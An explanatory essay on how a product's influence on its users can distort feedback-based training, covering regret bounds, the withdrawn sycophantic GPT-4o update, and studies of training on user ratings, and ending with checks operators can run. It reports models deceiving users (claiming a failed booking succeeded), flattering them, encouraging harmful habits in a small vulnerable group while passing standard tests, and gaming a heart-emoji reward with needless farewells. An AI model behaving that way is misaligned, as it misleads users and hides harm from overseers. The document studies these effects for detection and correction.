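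| Cause | Users given A | Users on the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside drift | 75 favour A, 25 favour B | 75 favour A, 25 favour B |
| Influence | 75 favour A, 25 favour B | 60 favour A, 40 favour B |
| Departure | 60 favour A, 20 favour B | 60 favour A, 40 favour B |

Among users given A, A's share is 75% in every row, so the cause can't be identified from their current choices. Comparing them with the group on the old version distinguishes outside drift from the other two causes, and counting the users who remain distinguishes departure from influence. In a real product, all three may happen at once.

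Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, encountered this problem in data from Claude.ai. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. Among conversations with user feedback, the share that posed a moderate or severe risk of these effects rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not determine why. Users may have come to trust AI more, or different kinds of users may have started leaving feedback.

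The right response to a change in feedback depends on its cause. A developer should usually update the model to follow a change that comes from outside the product, but if the product itself caused the change, retraining on the new feedback can reinforce it.

### Zero regret at opposite extremes

Suppose now that nobody leaves, but the share of users who favour A moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after each slot with A and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each slot with B. A share of p therefore becomes p + 0.1(1 − p) after a slot with A and 0.9p after a slot with B. The developer always deploys the majority's choice.

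| Slots completed | Share favouring A, starting at 55% | Share favouring A, starting at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 84% | 16% |
| 20 | 95% | 5% |
| 50 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The two products end at opposite extremes. Both have zero regret, because in every slot the developer deployed the response that most users preferred at the time.

Influence can also hide a mistake. If the true share of users favouring A is 55% and the developer asks 100 random users, there is about a 13% chance that most of them favour B. Deploying B is then the wrong choice for the first slot, but it lowers the share favouring A to 49.5%. From the second slot on, most users favour B, so regret stops growing.

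### Keeping up with changing preferences

Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best response under each round's preferences, whereas a fixed benchmark uses one response for the whole run. If users prefer A for 500 rounds and B for the next 500, a learner that always shows A may do as well as any fixed choice, even though it shows the less preferred response in half the rounds.

With K responses and no features, a dueling-bandit learner can have regret of order √(KT) while preferences stay fixed. If preferences switch M times and the learner restarts after each switch, its total regret is at most of order √((M + 1)KT). For K = 10 and T = 10,000, this is about 316 with no switches and 1,049 with ten. Restarting this way requires knowing when each switch happens, which a real learner isn't told. Saha and Gupta (2022), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary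 Dueling Bandits*, prove bounds of order √(MKT) for switches and V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) for gradual change, where V is the total amount of change. Average regret falls to zero only if M or V grows more slowly than T.

A change can be harmful even when V is small. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) measures V for one user by adding up the absolute changes in the weights the user gives to different aspects of a product. If we apply this measure to the shares favouring A and B, the product that starts at 55% has a V of only 0.9, however long it runs. By this standard the problem is easy, although the users go from a nearly even split to near unanimity.

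A learner that ignores feedback after preferences switch can have regret proportional to the number of rounds, T. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* for an agent that keeps a written memory of each user's preferences. The agent asks a question before acting only when it is uncertain, so if a user who used to like Coke now wants Sprite, it will confidently keep bringing Coke. If the switch comes halfway through 1,000 rounds, this agent makes 500 mistakes, whereas an agent that corrects its memory after the first complaint makes only one.

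The bound of one mistake per switch holds only if the complaint reveals the right action. A preference label reveals much less. If A beats B 73% of the time, B wins 27% of comparisons even when nothing has changed, so a learner needs many labels to recognise a switch.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) also reports linear regret after a shift for any policy that doesn't adapt. Its learner chooses among responses from existing language models and tracks its prediction error for each user. When an error is unusually large, the learner raises its uncertainty estimate for the features involved and explores them again. It keeps what it has learned about the other features, because a user who starts to want shorter answers probably still wants accurate ones.

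Experiments with PEARL used data from 1,500 users and 21 language models, with artificial changes in preferences. With moderate drift, PEARL scored 4 points higher than greedy selection, and models without online updates did worse than random choice. PEARL reacts to errors whatever their cause, so if the product has changed its users, faster adaptation may only speed up the move to one extreme.

### Counting the effects of earlier deployments

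Policy regret, introduced by Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, compares whole histories. Let u_t be the benefit in slot t, which may depend on everything deployed so far. Then

policy regret = max_y Σ_t u_t(y, …, y) − Σ_t u_t(y₁, …, y_t).

The first sum asks what would have happened if the developer had deployed y from the start and users had responded to that.

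Suppose 30% of users favour A at first. A user who favours A and receives it gains 1 unit of benefit, because explanations help them learn. A user who favours B and receives it gains 0.6, and everyone else gains nothing. The average benefit in the first slot is 0.42 with B and 0.30 with A, so a developer who follows current preferences deploys B. With the same rate of influence as before, B remains the better choice in every slot, and dynamic regret is zero.

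Over 100 slots, however, B gives a total benefit of about 58 per user. If the developer had deployed A throughout, users would have come to favour it and the total would have been about 93. Policy regret is therefore about 35. A gives less benefit than B for the first three slots and more from the fourth, so a developer relying on a short A/B test would choose B.

To bound policy regret, Arora and colleagues assume that benefits depend only on the last few slots. The learner can then hold each choice until earlier effects have passed. For a fixed list of options, this converts an algorithm with √T regret into one with policy regret of order T^(2/3). In the influence example, the starting preferences keep about 10% of their weight after 22 slots. With weekly slots, a developer would need five months to test each version this way.

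If there is no limit on how far back past choices can affect feedback, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret. The first choice could determine all later rewards, and the learner could not know in advance which choice was right. Users who leave permanently create this kind of effect.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose deployment changes the data they are trained on. It distinguishes stable models from optimal ones. A stable model is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An optimal model gives the best results once its effects on the data are included. In the last example, always deploying A and always deploying B are both stable in the long run, but A gives 1 unit per slot and B gives 0.6. A developer who keeps retraining on data from B would never discover that A is better.

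Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. The stable model is then also close to the optimal one. Language models don't have convex losses, but the KL penalty can have a similar stabilising effect. Suppose each style's reward is the share of users who favour it, the reference policy is uniform, and users' preferences eventually match how often they see each style. If the policy produces A with probability q, it is stable when

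q = σ(η · (2q − 1)).

For η up to 2, the only solution is q = 50%. At η = 5 there are also solutions at 0.7% and 99.3%, and a small initial lead determines which of these two the product approaches. The product still influences users under the stronger penalty, because their preferences move towards the even mixture of the reference policy.

None of these papers proves its result for RLHF with a language model. The dueling-bandit bounds allow preferences to change but don't account for the learner's effect on them. Liang and colleagues' agent edits a memory, and PEARL leaves the language models unchanged. Arora and colleagues assume numerical losses, and Perdomo and colleagues' result requires convexity. A bound for the full loop would also need assumptions about how users respond, how long the effects last and what happens to people who leave.

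### What user ratings did to GPT-4o

The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case in which user feedback helped to make a deployed model worse. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

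OpenAI's longer account, *expanding on sycophancy*, describes user ratings as one of several likely causes. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The reward based on user ratings probably amplified the sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

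*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with employees. OpenAI ran A/B tests on several candidate versions and released one known internally as HH, whose users preferred its responses and were more likely to return each day. The March version that OpenAI then restored was also too sycophantic, according to the company's chief executive.

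Random assignment makes outside drift an unlikely explanation for HH's lead. The case shows that return visits, like ratings, can favour a model that the developer later judges harmful. It doesn't show that HH changed anyone's preferences, since users who had always liked flattery would have produced the same results.

The reaction to GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, is harder to interpret. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered GPT-5 safer, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Months with the warmer GPT-4o may have changed what these users wanted, or people who disliked it may already have left.

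### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest responses. Other language models simulated the users.

In one task, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy task, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded encouragement. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else.

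In one task, the model could influence users in the sense used here. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

The safeguards had mixed results. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Using a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking. With 2% of users susceptible, the model scored no differently on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

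The experiment shows that models trained this way can learn to identify and exploit a small group of users, but it doesn't measure how often real users would reward such behaviour. The simulated users were written to have the weaknesses that the models exploited, and the models had at most 27 billion parameters.

### Evidence from real users

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested a milder version of this training on users of Meta AI. They trained a reward model to predict which responses would receive a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to about one message in 1,000. They then trained Llama 3 70B on this reward combined with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least one million prompts in a live test.

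| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Some of the extra hearts may therefore come from more farewells rather than better answers.

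The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 1% to 19% for the smaller increase and 19% to 37% for the larger. They are also calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one user may send many. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but this correlation doesn't show that training for hearts makes people stay. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether the new versions changed users' preferences.

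Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of influence in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In a three-week experiment, they randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to use none. The sycophantic group's preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the AI was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

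People in the sycophantic group felt increasingly understood over the three weeks. The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations, so this increase probably came from a change in the users. The effects were small. Nobody retrained the AI on the users' feedback, so the experiment covers only the AI's effect on users.

Other studies suggest that retraining on user feedback would reinforce sycophancy. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, mainly because they found it easy to talk to and felt understood. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses 9% higher. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users gave an objective AI 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They changed their stated opinions in about 37%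 of discussions, so a conversation may already have changed a user's view before they give a label. The number of messages per discussion was similar for all versions, so it would not have revealed the difference between them.

### Checks an operator can run

The checks below work best together, because each has a different blind spot.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
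| Keep a random group on an old version | The total effect of the new version, apart from outside drift | Whether users changed or left; effects that both versions share |
| Ask the same people to compare the same responses again | Changes of mind | The views of people who have left; the cause of a change |
| Measure retention by earlier preference | Uneven departure | Why people left; dependence among those who stayed |
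| Ask for a second judgement later | Regret after the consequences appear | Lasting influence that users approve of |
| Ask raters who don't use the product | A gap between users' standards and other people's | Users' circumstances; which side is right |

The operator can keep one group of users on the old version and compare their preferences with those of users on the new one. The operator has to assign users at random, because people who choose to keep an old version may differ from the rest. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in the share favouring A takes about 1,500 users in each group. The operator should count users, not messages. The comparison should include everyone originally assigned, because leaving out people who stop using the system will bias it. The groups must also stay separate long enough for any influence to appear, which means withholding any improvements from some users.

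If people repeat the same comparison and 15 of the 40 who chose B in January choose A in March, they have changed their minds, and the group on the old version helps to show why. The responses have to stay exactly the same, or a change in the model could look like a change in the users. Han and colleagues use a fixed check to track changes in the model instead. They score each new model's responses to the same 10,000 prompts with their reward model. Across ten versions not trained directly for hearts, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users actually gave hearts. Because the reward model is fixed, the check can't detect changes in users.

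**Retention by group.** In the opening example, 80% of users remain after three slots. Grouping users by their original preference shows that all of A's supporters stayed but only 51% of B's did. The operator can partly correct for this by giving each remaining B supporter a weight of about 1.95, which restores the original 60–40 split. The correction assumes that those who stayed resemble those who left. After ten slots, only about four of the 40 B supporters would remain, each with a weight of more than nine, so the estimate would be very unreliable.

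Averages can also hide harm to small groups, like the 2% of users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. If 2% of users receive a harmful answer in one of every 20 conversations, only one conversation in 1,000 overall contains one, so random checks would probably miss the problem. Sampling separately from users who seem vulnerable or dependent would find it much sooner.

**Delayed judgements.** Sharma and colleagues found above-average thumbs-up rates for conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, judgements or actions. But the rates were below average where users appeared to have acted on distorted judgements or decisions. Some users who had sent AI-written messages later said the words weren't really theirs. Operators can ask for a second rating a week later, but many users won't reply, and those who have stopped using the system are the hardest to reach.

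Suppose users prefer the new version's answers to the old version's 75% of the time, while outside raters who have used neither version are evenly split. Users may have learned something that the outside raters don't know, or the product may have lowered users' standards. Outside raters are also less useful when the problem isn't visible in the text. For example, they can't recognise a false claim that a booking succeeded unless they see that it failed.

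### Which preferences should count

Even with perfect measurements, the developer would still have to decide which preferences to serve. In the example that starts with 30% favouring A, 20 slots of A raise its support to 91%, while 20 slots of B raise B's support from 70% to 96%. Most users would endorse either decision afterwards, although B was the better choice by their original preferences.

One option is to score the product by the preferences people had before they encountered it, so the developer can't raise the score by changing what users prefer. But a tutor whose students come to enjoy mathematics has also changed their preferences, and few people would want the tutor to aim only for what the students liked on the first day.

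Counting current preferences respects people's right to change their minds. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an earlier dispute at OpenAI over companion chatbots, in which some employees argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The objection to counting current preferences is that a developer could create demand and then cite it as justification. Someone who misses a flattering chatbot has a real preference, but satisfying it may leave them worse off by their own earlier standards.

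Sharma and colleagues consider influence harmful when it distorts someone's beliefs or leads to judgements and actions that don't fit their deeper values. These are the values that guide a person's choices across many situations. This definition allows for learning, but a developer can rarely observe such values directly. Regret is a useful sign of harm, but people may never notice that they were misled, so its absence proves little. Sharma and colleagues also reject the idea that an AI should replace the user's values with its own, however good its intentions. They acknowledge that high ratings for these conversations could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else.

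A developer could avoid the question by measuring benefits directly, as in the policy-regret example with its values of 1 and 0.6, but someone had to choose those values. If B's supporters also gained 1 unit, always deploying B would give a total of 97 over 100 slots, and A would be the worse choice.
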